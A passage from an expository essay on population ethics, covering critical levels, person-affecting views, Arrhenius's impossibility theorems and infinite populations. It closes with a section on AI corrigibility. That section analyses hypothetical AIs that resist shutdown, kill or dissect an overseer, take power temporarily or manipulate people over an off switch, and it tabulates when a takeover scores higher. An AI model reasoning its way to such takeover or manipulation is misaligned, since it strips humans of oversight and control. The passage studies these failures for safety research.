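In the replacement case, the decades of the long life then contribute −1 and seven 1s, totaling 6. With the replacement, the eight decades contribute −1, 1, 1, 1, −0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1, totaling 4.4. The critical-level rule is therefore a sum over states, provided the state records who has just come into existence. Whether the objective is state-based depends on how we describe the states, as with the marker for the private office in the first section.

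Broome prefers to subtract the critical level when a person is created rather than when they die, partly because this can explain why many people consider an infant's death less bad than a young adult's. Suppose each period of life has a welfare of 1, the critical level is 3, and becoming a person takes two periods, with half the critical level subtracted in each. A full life of four periods is then worth 1, the life of a young adult who dies after two periods is worth −1, and the life of an infant who dies after one is worth −0.5. Compared with a full life, the young adult's death makes the history worse by 2 and the infant's by 1.5.

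A positive critical level also avoids what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Without a critical level, 1,000 lives at welfare 0.1 have a total value of 100, which is more than the 80 for ten lives at welfare 8. With a critical level of 2, the totals are −1,900 and 60.

Under this rule, adding lives worth living can make a history worse. With a critical level of 2, a hundred lives at 1 have a value of −100, while ten lives at −1 have a value of −30. The rule therefore ranks ten lives not worth living above a hundred that are. This is the *sadistic conclusion*. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, prove that no rule meeting their basic axioms can avoid both the sadistic and repugnant conclusions, ignore the welfare of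 people whom a choice doesn't affect, and never favor adding a life that isn't worth living. They still defend positive critical levels.

### The shape of a life

So far, we have treated the value of a life as the sum of the welfare in its moments. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that this is generally wrong. A life with welfare levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has the same total as one with levels of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but Velleman thinks most people would consider the improving life better. His argument requires only that this preference is reasonable, not that everyone shares it, because if a life's value were the sum of its moments, neither life could be better than the other.

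The philosopher Michael Slote explains such preferences by giving more weight to goods that come late in life. Velleman disagrees. He suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about their own life would be indifferent between having ten successful years in their thirties and having them in their fifties. In his view, timing matters when it changes the story of the life. An election victory after years of struggle rewards the struggle, while a lottery win makes it superfluous. If the politician is equally well off at every moment in both lives, no set of weights for different ages could distinguish them.

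Adding up moments can't capture this difference unless the description of each moment includes the story. Separability of lives allows for the difference because it doesn't limit how the parts of one life interact. The shape of a life can also affect whether the replacement is better. If the first person's early decades were a struggle that the later ones would have redeemed, the complete life could be worth more than 8, and letting the person live might be better even according to total utilitarianism.

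### Where one life ends and another begins

Any rule that subtracts something for each life has to count lives. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley argues that this makes too much depend on small facts about identity. Thornley imagines a machine that replaces some of Emile's cells with those of a possible person called Leah. At the lowest setting nothing changes, and at the highest the person who walks out is entirely like Leah. Emile has a welfare of 5 before entering, and whoever walks out has a welfare of 4 afterwards.

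With a critical level of 4, this history is worth 9 − 4 = 5 if it contains one life, and (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1 if it contains two. If Emile stays out of the machine and has a life worth 6 or 8, the history is worth 2 or 4. So if there is a sharp boundary between one life and two, replacing a few more cells changes the history from better than both alternatives to worse than both.

The charge could instead rise gradually as the person who leaves the machine becomes less like Emile. Thornley then imagines a scientist who can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun with a welfare of 9 or an entirely new person with a welfare of 10. The new person contributes 10 − 4 = 6, so the duplicate is better if its charge is below 3. To decide, the scientist would have to find out how closely the duplicate's memories and desires match those of Tutankhamun, who died more than three thousand years ago.

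On a stricter account, a life ends for good as soon as the brain stops existing, however briefly. This settles Tutankhamun's case, but a wonderful life with occasional brief gaps in the brain's existence would count as many short lives, each with its own deduction from the total. With enough gaps, it would be worse than a population of awful lives.

Thornley takes these problems as reasons to favor total utilitarianism, which gives Emile's history a value of 9 at every setting. But total utilitarianism avoids the problems by ignoring the boundaries between lives, which is also why it implies that the replacement is acceptable.

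### Should the dead count?

Tutankhamun's case resembles a well-known objection to *average utilitarianism*, which ranks histories by the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate it with a parent who can spend resources on a disabled child, or have a second child and spend them on the second. In the first option, the parent has a welfare of 6 and the child 5. In the second, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead. If Euclid's welfare was 4, the averages are 5 and 4, so average utilitarianism ranks the first option higher. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so it ranks the second option higher.

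The usual form of this objection is that whether it is good to have a child shouldn't depend on research into how well the ancient Egyptians lived. According to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Jeff McMahan first raised the objection in 1981, and Parfit gave it this form in 1984.

An agent might need the same research to decide whether to kill someone. Suppose 1,000 people lived before the replacement case, with an average welfare of a. If the first person lives on, the overall average is a + (8 − a)/1,001. If they are replaced, it is a + (8.4 − 2a)/1,002. Sparing the person is better if a is 2, but replacing them is better if a is 0.2.

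The numerators in these formulas are what a critical-level rule would give with a critical level of a, and the denominators are almost equal when many other people have lived. Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, that average utilitarianism converges to critical-level utilitarianism as the unaffected population grows, so the welfare of past and distant people effectively sets the critical level.

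In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each year and adds up these yearly averages. The aim is to keep averages without letting ancient lives, such as those of the Egyptians, affect the value of a new one. The lives of people born in the same year still affect it.

A more thorough solution is to require that the dead make no difference to choices that can't affect them. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, call their version of this axiom *independence of the utilities of the dead*. Their model lets population size, lifetime utilities, lengths of life and birth dates vary. They use the axiom to characterize *critical-level generalized utilitarianism*, which ranks histories by the sum, over everyone who ever lives, of

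g(uᵢ) − g(c).

Here uᵢ is a person's lifetime utility, c is a fixed critical level, and g is a continuous, increasing function with g(0) = 0. A life that is already over adds the same amount to every option, so it cancels out when we compare options. It doesn't cancel out of an average, because adding people changes the number we divide by.

The result doesn't fix c or g. Total utilitarianism belongs to the family, with c = 0 and g(u) = u, so independence of the dead doesn't by itself count against the replacement. The formula also leaves open how to derive a person's lifetime utility from the moments of their life, so it is compatible with Velleman's view.

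Living people's pasts can still matter. Suppose g is the square root, and two people have lifetime utilities of 1 and 9 so far. Three more units of utility would raise the first person's g(u) from 1 to 2, but the second person's only from 3 to about 3.46. The rule therefore gives priority to the person with the worse past, even if both are equally well off now.

Blackorby and colleagues also show that their framework rules out discounting the welfare of later generations. As their 2001 paper explains, the same person may be born at different dates in two histories. If everyone is equally well off in both, strong Pareto, applied to people instead of periods, makes the histories equally good, so being born later can't reduce the weight given to a person's welfare. *Birth-date dependent population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) weakens strong Pareto so that birth dates can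 matter.

### What the rules recommend for existing people

An agent that maximized average welfare at each moment would have reason to kill people. Blackorby and colleagues note that average utilitarianism, applied to a single period, recommends painlessly killing anyone whose welfare is below the average if this affects nobody else. If two people have welfare levels of 1 and 3, killing the first raises the average from 2 to 3. Averaging over complete lives avoids this, because a person who is killed has a shorter life but still counts in the average.

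Even if we add up lifetime welfare, an early death can raise the total when long lives count at more times than short ones. In an example from Grill, one person lives for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 90, and another can live for 80 years with 50 or for 70 years with 48. If we average the lifetime welfare of everyone alive in each year and add up the years, the total is 130 higher when the second person dies at 70. Grill avoids this by counting each life only in the year it starts.

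Total utilitarianism leads to the *replaceability argument*. If a farmer kills a happy pig painlessly and breeds another that is just as happy, total welfare doesn't fall. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, traces the argument to the essayist Leslie Stephen, who in 1896 defended eating meat on the grounds that pigs would not exist without the demand for bacon. Singer says total utilitarians must accept the argument in principle, because they treat sentient beings as if they were receptacles for something valuable. He adds that it seems to go much further than its defenders want. Without some reason to prefer happy people to other happy beings, it implies that we should eliminate almost all humans to make room for much larger numbers of small, happy animals.

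Singer argues that self-aware beings are different because they can want to go on living. Killing them thwarts this desire, and satisfying a new being's desires doesn't make up for it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why not, if other people's preferences can outweigh the desire to live. Singer replies that a new desire is like a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. We don't make ourselves thirsty because we have plenty of water. But every life leaves some desires unsatisfied, so on this view alone it would be better if nobody had been born. Singer therefore adds a second kind of value, which good lives have independently of anyone's preferences.

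McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this addition undoes the defense. If the value of a good life can outweigh the desires a new person will fail to satisfy, then enough new lives can also outweigh one person's desire to go on living. If it can't outweigh those unsatisfied desires, having children is wrong. McMahan also rejects the comparison with debts, because people begin life without desires and their lives go better when they acquire and fulfill new ones.

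Another critic, commenting on Singer's chapter, disputes the line between animals and people, pointing out that a cow walking toward greener grass has a desire it can satisfy only by staying alive. *Against Animal Replaceability* argues that the new animal's life can't justify the killing, because that life results from killing and breeding together, not from the killing alone. This argument doesn't protect anyone from an agent that ranks whole histories, since such an agent chooses the killing and the breeding as one sequence.

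A critical level protects the first person from being killed to make room for one replacement, but not for two. After four decades, letting the first person live adds 4 to the history, and one replacement adds 4.4 − 2 = 2.4. If the killing made room for two such replacements, they would add 4.8, and an agent maximizing this sum would kill. Similarly, McMahan holds that a person's interest in continuing to live counts for much more than the reason to create someone new, but concedes that enough new people could still outweigh it.

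For this reason, McMahan rejects utilitarianism and adds a constraint against killing people, which could be overridden only in extreme conditions. None of the rules in this section can express such a constraint. If the first person had died naturally after four decades and the second had then been born, the history would contain the same lives with the same welfare, so every rule would give it the same value as the history with the killing.

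## Can the value of new people depend on who already exists?

The rules in the last section give a life the same weight whether or not the person living it already exists. Many people would treat the two cases differently. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this attitude as favoring "making people happy" but being neutral about "making happy people". *Person-affecting views* build on the same idea. On the simplest of these views, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.

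On such a view, the replacement in the last section, where a killer cuts a life short and a new person takes the victim's place, is wrong. The victim loses four decades of good life. The newcomer gains nothing, because otherwise they would never have existed, so no number of newcomers could outweigh the loss. But if the first person had been about to die anyway, the same sequence of lives would involve no loss. And once the newcomer is alive, killing them would be a loss too. So what counts as a loss depends on who exists when the agent chooses, and on what would otherwise have happened to them.

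Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, sets out two of Narveson's arguments. One is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would be worse for them, but someone who never exists has no level of welfare. The other is that our duty to promote welfare is a duty to the people whose welfare it is, so we fail nobody if we don't create someone.

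Broome also finds the attitude in economics. A young person whose life we save will probably have children and grandchildren, yet economists who study the value of saving lives almost never count those descendants' welfare as a benefit.

### Three plans for Bob

Suppose a couple who haven't conceived a child are considering three plans: no Bob, Bob with a lifetime welfare of 1, and Bob with a lifetime welfare of 5. The choice affects nobody else. If adding Bob is neutral at both levels, and "neutral" means "equally good", then no Bob is as good as Bob at 1 and as good as Bob at 5. By transitivity, Bob at 1 is as good as Bob at 5. But those two histories contain the same people, and Bob is better off in the second.

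Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, uses an argument of this form to show that there can be at most one level of welfare, a critical level, at which adding a person is exactly as good as not adding them. But the attitude Narveson described was supposed to cover a wide range of good lives.

The contradiction can also lead the couple to a bad result, one step at a time:

1. They plan to have Bob at 5.
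2. Someone offers them a cent to have no child. Not having Bob is neutral, so they accept.
3. Someone offers them another cent to have Bob at 1. Having Bob is neutral, so they accept.

They have gained two cents, and Bob will have a welfare of 1 instead of 5. If someone offers to restore the original plan for a dollar, they will pay, because they want any child they have to be happy. They are then back where they started, but 98 cents poorer. *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* describes the same circle of trades for a possible person called Alice.

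The problem remains if creating happy people has some value but less than helping existing ones. Suppose a new person's welfare counts a tenth as much as an existing person's. Creating Bob at welfare 1 is then 0.1 better than not creating him, and creating him at 5 is 0.5 better, but once he exists, raising him from 1 to 5 is worth 4. Starting without Bob, the couple create him at 1 without giving anything up, then give up 3 units of their own welfare to raise him to 5, and then accept 1 unit in exchange for returning to the outcome where he doesn't exist. They end up where they started, but with 2 fewer units of welfare.

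### Whose losses count?

Some person-affecting views avoid the circle by specifying whose welfare matters. On *presentism*, only people who exist now count. Before Bob's conception, a presentist doesn't care whether he will have 1 or 5, so the three steps above don't make things worse by the presentist's ranking. But the presentist then can't judge that 5 is better than 1 until Bob is born. At that point, a presentist who had earlier taken a cent to switch Bob from 5 to 1 would pay a dollar to switch him back. The presentist's ranking can be complete and transitive at every moment, but it changes with each birth. A commenter on the money-pump post points out that a presentist who foresees such a change has reason to refuse the earlier trade.

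*Necessitarianism* counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Another commenter illustrates how it differs from presentism with the last creature on Earth, who can leave the planet pristine or wreck it before dying. An alien who is not yet born will later live there. For a presentist the damage doesn't matter, but for a necessitarian it does, because the alien will exist either way. *Actualism* counts everyone who will actually exist, so whether Bob's welfare matters depends on what the couple decide.

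All these views depend on there being a fact about who counts as an extra person. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses cases in which one person divides into two to argue that person-affecting views either face versions of their rivals' problems, and so lose their apparent advantages, or are less person-affecting than they seemed.

### Plans that we can't compare

Another response is to give up completeness. No Bob is then incomparable to both Bob at 1 and Bob at 5, meaning that it is neither better, worse, nor equally good. Incomparability isn't transitive, so Bob at 5 can still be better than Bob at 1.

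One way to make this precise is to use a range of critical levels instead of a single one. Broome calls this *critical-band utilitarianism*. One history is better than another if its sum of wᵢ − c is higher for every critical level c in the band, where wᵢ is each person's lifetime welfare. Suppose the band runs from 0 to 10 and Bob's welfare is 5. He contributes 5 if c is 0 and −5 if c is 10, so a history with Bob is incomparable with the same history without him. But a history where Bob's welfare is 5 is still better by 4 than the same history where it is 1, whatever c is.

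The cost is that adding people can cancel out harms to others. Consider three histories:

- A: a man has 6, and a certain woman never exists.
- B: the man has 6, and the woman has 1.
- C: the man has 5, and the woman has 5.

C is better than B, because it has more welfare and distributes it equally. B isn't worse than A, because adding the woman is neutral. If C were worse than A, B would be too, so C can't be worse than A. Yet going from A to C harms the man, and the only other change is adding the woman, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral one should together be bad. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out good and bad changes.

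The effect grows with the number of people. With the same band, a million additional lives at 5 contribute anything from −5 million to 5 million. Even if existing people lose 4 million units of welfare, the resulting history is incomparable with the original. Broome applies the point to climate change, which he expects to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year and to change how many people are ever born. If the change in population is large enough, we can no longer say that climate change is bad. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the neutral range. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) replies that neutrality is defensible if we interpret it correctly.

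Greedy neutrality blocks one argument for creating happy people, which a commenter on the money-pump post credits to Tomi Francis. Suppose a hundred people each have a welfare of 40. We could raise them to 41 and add ten billion people at 5, which seems better because everyone who already exists gains and the new people are happy. We could then return the hundred to 40 and raise the ten billion to 9, which also seems better. By transitivity, the final history is better than the first, although it differs only in containing ten billion more happy people. With a critical band from 0 to 10, the first step isn't an improvement, because the new lives contribute anything from −50 billion to 50 billion, and the hundred people's total gain of 100 is too small to outweigh that range.

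### Rankings that depend on the options

A couple might say that having Bob at 1 is fine if the only alternative is not having him, but wrong if they could have had him at 5. *Harm-minimization views* give this result by measuring harm as how far each person falls short of the best they could have had. If all three plans are available, having Bob at 1 involves a harm of 4 and the other plans involve none. If the couple can't have Bob at 5, having him at 1 involves no harm either. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025) similarly proposes that adding people is neutral only if no other outcome would be better for them.

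The ranking can be complete and transitive for any fixed set of options, but we give up transitivity across sets. The option without Bob ties with Bob at 1 when those are the only two options, and it ties with Bob at 5 when those are the only two. But Bob at 5 beats Bob at 1, and no single transitive ranking gives all three results.

A commenter defends such choices with the example of a person who would like a child but finds good parenting too much trouble. They would rather have a child and neglect it than have none, but would rather have none than be a good parent. If good parenting is possible, neglect is impermissible, so they remain childless. This goes against one of their own preferences, but no child exists who could complain.

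The economist Partha Dasgupta developed a more general procedure. It first compares options that contain the same people and selects the best for those people, giving everyone equal weight. It then compares the selected options from the point of view of the people who exist now, giving others a lower weight. Broome tests it on a couple with one child who are considering a second. If possible people have a weight of 0.1, the options have these values:

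| Option | Parents | First child | Second child | Value before conception | Value after conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal upbringing | 4 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14.1 | 15 |
| No second child | 4 and 4 | 5 | None | 13 | No longer available |
| Equal upbringing | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 12.4 | 16 |

The unequal upbringing has the highest value before conception, but the equal one has the highest afterwards. Dasgupta's procedure accounts for this reversal by first selecting the equal upbringing, whose value after conception is 16 against 15 for the unequal one. It then compares the equal upbringing with having no second child, using the values before conception, and prefers having no second child, by 13 to 12.4.

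Broome objects that the result depends on the second child's identity. Suppose the second child in the unequal upbringing would be a different person, with the same welfare of 1. The two upbringings then contain different people, so the first stage no longer eliminates the unequal one, and it wins the second stage with 14.1. Broome also questions giving possible people less weight. Someone who may never exist has no claim to being created, so a possible child isn't like an outsider with a weaker claim to join the family.

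Ranking the options together protects the couple only if they consider all the options at once. If offers arrive one by one, they may still go from Bob at 5 to no Bob and then to Bob at 1. They could avoid this by choosing a whole plan in advance and keeping to it, or by following the rule from the second section against accepting anything worse than an option already turned down. Under that rule, they must refuse Bob at 1 because they have already turned down Bob at 5.

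This solution gives up independence of past choices, since whether a couple may have Bob at 1 depends on whether they earlier turned down Bob at 5. A couple who turned him down must remain childless even if Bob at 5 has become impossible and Bob at 1 would have a life worth living. The rule also governs only their choices, so if they still regard no Bob as exactly as good as each of the other plans, their ranking remains contradictory even though they no longer act on it.

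### Happy lives and miserable lives

Few people are neutral about creating someone whose life would be full of suffering. In *Utilitarianism and new generations* (1967), Narveson held that a possible child's happiness is no reason by itself to have the child, while its misery is a reason not to. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* calls such a pair of claims the *Procreation Asymmetry*. It defines a happy person as one whose life is worth living and a miserable person as one whose life is not.

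Narveson's argument about existence doesn't explain the asymmetry. If existing can't be better for Bob than never existing, because he would have no welfare to compare if he never existed, then it can't be worse for him either. A history with Bob at −3 would then be worse for nobody. The argument about duty works better, because the couple wrong someone if they have Bob at −3 but wrong nobody if they don't have him at 5.

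A critical band can produce the asymmetry by starting at 0 and having no upper limit. Adding Bob at −3 then makes a history worse at every critical level in the band, while adding him at any positive welfare level makes it neither better nor worse. But this builds the asymmetry into the band's position without explaining it.

Risk raises a further difficulty. Suppose a child has a 99% chance of a life at welfare level 5 and a 1% chance of a life at −3. If misery counts against having the child and happiness counts for nothing, the expected value of having the child is −0.03, and similar reasoning would count against almost every birth. A view that avoids this must let happiness offset the risk of misery without making happiness a reason to create anyone.

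Broome suggests that the intuition may be partly about responsibility rather than value. Even if having Bob at 5 would make the world better, the couple might do nothing wrong by remaining childless. This view lets us keep a complete and transitive ranking of histories, but the ranking no longer determines what an agent should do. An agent that simply maximized it would still create people.

### Arrhenius's theorems

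The difficulties aren't limited to person-affecting views. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems showing that no ranking of populations satisfies certain sets of plausible conditions. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs. The second theorem concerns three conditions on a transitive ranking:

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations have the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better.
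- Dominance addition: raising everyone in an equal population to the same higher level, and adding people at one positive level, gives a population at least as good as the original.
- Inequality aversion: take any three levels and any number of people at the highest. If there are enough people at the lowest level, moving everyone to the middle level gives a population at least as good.

Together these imply the repugnant conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people have excellent lives at 100, and a life at 3 is barely worth living.

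1. Raise the 1,000 people to 101 and add 99,000 people at 1. By dominance addition, the result is at least as good.
2. Move everyone to 2. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good if the second group is large enough. For someone who adds up welfare, 99,000 is enough, because the first group loses 99 each and the second gains 1 each.
3. Raise everyone to 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.

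So 100,000 lives at 3 are better than 1,000 lives at 100. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject one of the three conditions or transitivity.

Simple person-affecting comparisons lead to a circle here. If the original 1,000 people exist throughout, the first step benefits them and adds only happy people. The other two steps are between histories that contain the same people. But compared directly with the first history, the last is worse for the original 1,000 people, who fall from 100 to 3, and better for nobody.

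Allowing incomparability avoids the circle because dominance addition then fails. With a critical band from 0 to 10, the population in the first step is incomparable with the original. Thomas notes, however, that a weaker form of dominance addition, on which the original is simply not better, still has the uncomfortable result that the 1,000 excellent lives are not at least as good as the 100,000 lives at 3.

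Completeness matters more in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000), because the proof relies on it. Arrhenius doubts that treating some populations as incomparable is a satisfactory way to escape the theorem. If only welfare matters and we can compare it between people, it is unclear why a population with excellent lives should be incomparable with one whose lives are barely worth living.

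Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, doesn't assume completeness and replaces the more controversial conditions. Egalitarian dominance remains, and the theorem adds four conditions:

- General non-extreme priority: a slight loss for one person is acceptable if it raises enough others from very low positive welfare to very high welfare.
- Non-elitism: a slight loss for one better-off person is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
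- Weak non-sadism: some number of lives at some negative level is so bad that adding any number of lives with positive welfare is at least as good as adding them.
- Weak quality addition: for any existing population, there is a group of excellent lives and a group of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

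Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof and repaired it by slightly strengthening the last condition. The corrected theorem shows that the first four conditions conflict with this stronger version.

All these theorems also assume that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021) explains that denying this allows *lexical* views, on which some differences in welfare take absolute priority over others. Such a view can reject inequality aversion, because no number of small gains near the bottom need outweigh the loss of an excellent life. But then there must be a drop that is more than slight somewhere between an excellent life and a poor one.

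*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) concludes that if a set of ethical principles requires a circle of world states, each better than the next, no objective function for an AI system can satisfy all of those principles.

### Adding people to an endless population

Theorists who study endless populations often number the people and compare person 1 with person 1, person 2 with person 2, and so on. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, argue that these numbers needn't correspond to particular people. A climate policy, for example, changes who has children and when, so person 7 under one policy may not exist under another. They therefore strengthen finite anonymity to *strong anonymity*, on which any reordering of welfare levels, even of infinitely many, leaves a history equally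 good. They add four milder axioms. Two are monotonicity and continuity from the fifth section, applied to people instead of periods. The other two are:

- Very weak transfer: there is some rate, however low, at which a richer person's loss is acceptable for the sake of a poorer person's gain.
- Critical-level consistency: adding one person at a given level is acceptable exactly when adding infinitely many people at that level is.

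From these five axioms, Asheim and colleagues prove that adding people to an endless population never makes it better, however happy they are.

Take a population with welfare levels of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Whether we add Bob at 0 or at 1, the population still has infinitely many people at each level. The new history is a reordering of the old one, so the two are equally good.

Adding Bob at 5 takes a longer argument. Suppose a richer person's loss of 0.1 is acceptable if a poorer person gains 1. Start with Bob and another person, Carol, both at 1. Raising Bob to 1.1 and lowering Carol to 0 can't be an improvement, because the reverse change is acceptable. We can then return Carol to 1 without making the history better or worse, since infinitely many others remain at 0 and 1. Bob at 1.1 is therefore no better than Bob at 1. After forty such rounds, Bob is at 5, and the history is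 still no better than the one without him. By monotonicity, it is also no worse.

More generally, adding people at or above the limit inferior, which is 0 in this example, makes no difference, but adding people below it can make a history worse, even if their lives are good. If everyone in an endless population is at 10, the rank-discounted sum from the fifth section falls when we add someone at 5, because the worst-off person has the greatest weight.

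This neutrality has a different source from Narveson's. On a person-affecting view, it matters which people already exist. Under strong anonymity, identities make no difference, but the value of a new life still depends on how well off everyone else is.

The axioms also make us indifferent to many gains for existing people. For example, levels of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on are no better than 0 for everyone, although half the people seem to have gained. Asheim and colleagues grant that strong anonymity is hard to defend when the same people exist in both histories, and that their theorem may strengthen the case against it. They think the objection is weaker when the choice changes how many people each generation contains, because then there is no natural way to match people across the two histories.

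## Does valuing conduct make an agent easier to correct?

McMahan's constraint against killing, from the seventh section, limits what an agent may do, however good the resulting lives would be. Some AI researchers hope that preferences about conduct could also keep capable machines under human control. They call an AI *corrigible* if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steve Byrnes adds that such an AI repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, and doesn't press the switch or persuade anyone else to.

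Preferences about the distant future tend to make an agent harder to correct. Suppose an AI cares only about the number of paperclips in the year 2100. It expects a billion if it keeps running and a million if its operators shut it down today. Keeping the operators away from the switch leads to more paperclips, and the AI places no value on anything that happens before then. An AI with a kinder goal can also resist correction. Byrnes imagines one that wants whatever future its overseer would prefer. It might resist shutdown, kill the overseer, take apart the overseer's brain to learn those preferences in full, and then bring about that future.

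People who want to be able to switch off a machine want that ability all along, not only at some later date. Byrnes therefore suspects that preferences purely about future states are fundamentally opposed to corrigibility.

### Winding up in control and remaining in control

Byrnes proposes an AI that gives every plan two scores. One measures how well the plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips", and the other how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI picks a plan that does well on both. It would learn these ideas from books and videos, much as people learn what "going to the football game" means. The football idea covers what we do now and what we expect during and after the game, so a preference based on it isn't a ranking of states at some later time.

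The wording of the second idea matters because "the humans will eventually wind up in control", unlike "the humans will remain in control", permits a plan that disempowers people now and restores their power much later.

Suppose an AI has two plans. If it only assists people, there is a 20% chance that a rival takes power after two years and never gives it back. If the AI takes power itself for three years, it can eliminate the rival and is then certain to hand power back. The better plan depends on how the AI values human control:

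| What the AI values | Assist | Take power, then return it | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control at the end | 0.8 | 1 | Take power |
| Years of control, out of 10 | 8.4 | 7 | Assist |
| Years of control, out of 100 | 80.4 | 97 | Take power |
| Control in every year | 0.8 | 0 | Assist |

A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that "remain in control" is an ordinary preference about the future, that humans are in control at all future times. But if the AI adds up years of human control, as in the middle rows, enough later years of control outweigh the years lost to any temporary takeover. Only the rule in the last row excludes the takeover, but under that rule every possible history has a value of 0 after a single year without human control, so the AI then has no reason to give power back.

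Another reader pointed out that being able to turn off an AI depends on what *would* happen if someone pressed the switch. Suppose the AI most prefers histories in which nobody presses the switch, then those in which someone presses it and the AI turns off, and last those in which someone presses it and the AI stays on. It would obey the switch, but it would also have a reason to manipulate people into not pressing it. If we swap the first two, it has a reason to provoke people into pressing it. Byrnes replied that the AI could give a low score to any history in which it manipulates people, and that the concept it learns would have to involve causes and counterfactuals.

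### What if the AI learns the wrong idea of control?

One commenter predicted that the AI's idea of human control would have bugs, and that the AI would then turn the universe into paperclips. To see how this could happen, suppose the AI scores each plan by multiplying the number of paperclips, in millions, by a rating for human control between 0 and 1. An honest plan yields 5 million paperclips and a control rating of 1, so it scores 5. A takeover yields 20 million and should get a control rating of 0. If a flaw in the AI's idea of control raises that rating to 0.3, the takeover scores 6 and the AI prefers it.

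An AI that always put control first would still choose the honest plan here. But it would choose the takeover if the flaw gave that plan a full score of 1, perhaps because officials keep their titles while the AI writes all their briefings. The more plans an AI can search through, the more likely it is to find one like this.

Byrnes calls this problem important, hard and unsolved. An AI might notice when a plan separates things that normally go together, such as holding office and making decisions, and then lower the plan's score or ask a human. Byrnes also isn't confident that "the humans remain in control" is exactly the right idea, and suggests combining it with others, such as "I'm being helpful".

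A critic in the comments found this too vague. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had tried for years without finding a satisfactory mathematical definition of a corrigible agent. The critic wanted Byrnes to write down the objective for a toy environment, and asked whether an AI that weighted control heavily enough to be safe would still be useful. Such an AI might also take many steps that each seem harmless but together disempower people.

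Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to express such fuzzy, learned ideas mathematically, and that the essay was meant to rebut claims that the approach *can't* work. The essay shows that a preference for continued human control is possible, but not that anyone can train an AI to have a sound one. Byrnes has since become somewhat more skeptical of this line of research.

### Would goals about the future crowd out the rest?

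Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that a powerful AI will have some goals about the future. To invent a technology, an agent has to choose steps based on where they lead and set itself new subgoals. But people have other preferences alongside such goals, and they still invented rocket engines. Byrnes accepts that this mixture makes an AI less effective at reaching its goals, since an AI that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control.

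Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, considers three reasons to expect that only goals about the future will survive. One is that AIs with no other concerns may defeat the rest. Byrnes expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead, and thinks it could do so while caring about more than results. John von Neumann had ordinary human motives, yet a million fast copies of him working together could probably prevent any rival from appearing. This argument is weaker if many AIs of similar ability compete for a long time.

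Another reason is that training that selects for high reward may eventually produce systems that plan for reward and care about nothing else. Byrnes takes this possibility seriously when reward depends only on outward behavior, as it usually does. Byrnes thinks the human brain produces compassion with a different kind of reward, but nobody yet knows how to build one like it for an AI.

The remaining reason is that an AI that reflects on its own preferences may discard those that get in the way of its long-term goals. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated, because an AI that wants humans to remain in control would rate a plan to remove that preference poorly. He also objects to picturing such a preference as a rule that the AI obeys grudgingly while looking for loopholes, since someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts all their intelligence into being one.

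A commenter answered that even an enthusiastic agent looks for ways to reach its other goals without breaking its rule. The agent sees what we might call loopholes as clever solutions, so its sincerity doesn't help if the rule is flawed.

All these arguments concern very capable AIs. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that we don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue with extreme force. It describes the danger as less worrying at intermediate levels of capability, where AIs could already help with safety research.

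### Did Yudkowsky mean only final states?

*Foom & Doom 2* originally said that Yudkowsky expected a superintelligent AI, by default, to care only about the future after its actions are over. A commenter called this a straw man and said none of the links Byrnes gave supported it. Byrnes replied that the pizza argument from the second section fails unless Yudkowsky assumed preferences about final outcomes.

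The commenter replied that Yudkowsky usually makes the assumed preferences clear. In one example from the same essay, a hospital administrator cares only about the number of lives saved. Yudkowsky also writes that it isn't mathematically improper to value the feeling of certainty while making a decision, a feeling that is not part of a final state. A reader of Byrnes's earlier essay had already noted that papers on corrigibility define utility over histories or give a reward at every step.

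This evidence shows that the mathematics Yudkowsky and MIRI use allows preferences over whole histories. It doesn't settle which preferences Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI to have, which is the question that matters for corrigibility. Byrnes was not persuaded but added a caveat to the post. The commenter agreed with Byrnes that advanced AIs will probably have a mixture of preferences.

### A rule about conduct and a goal about conduct

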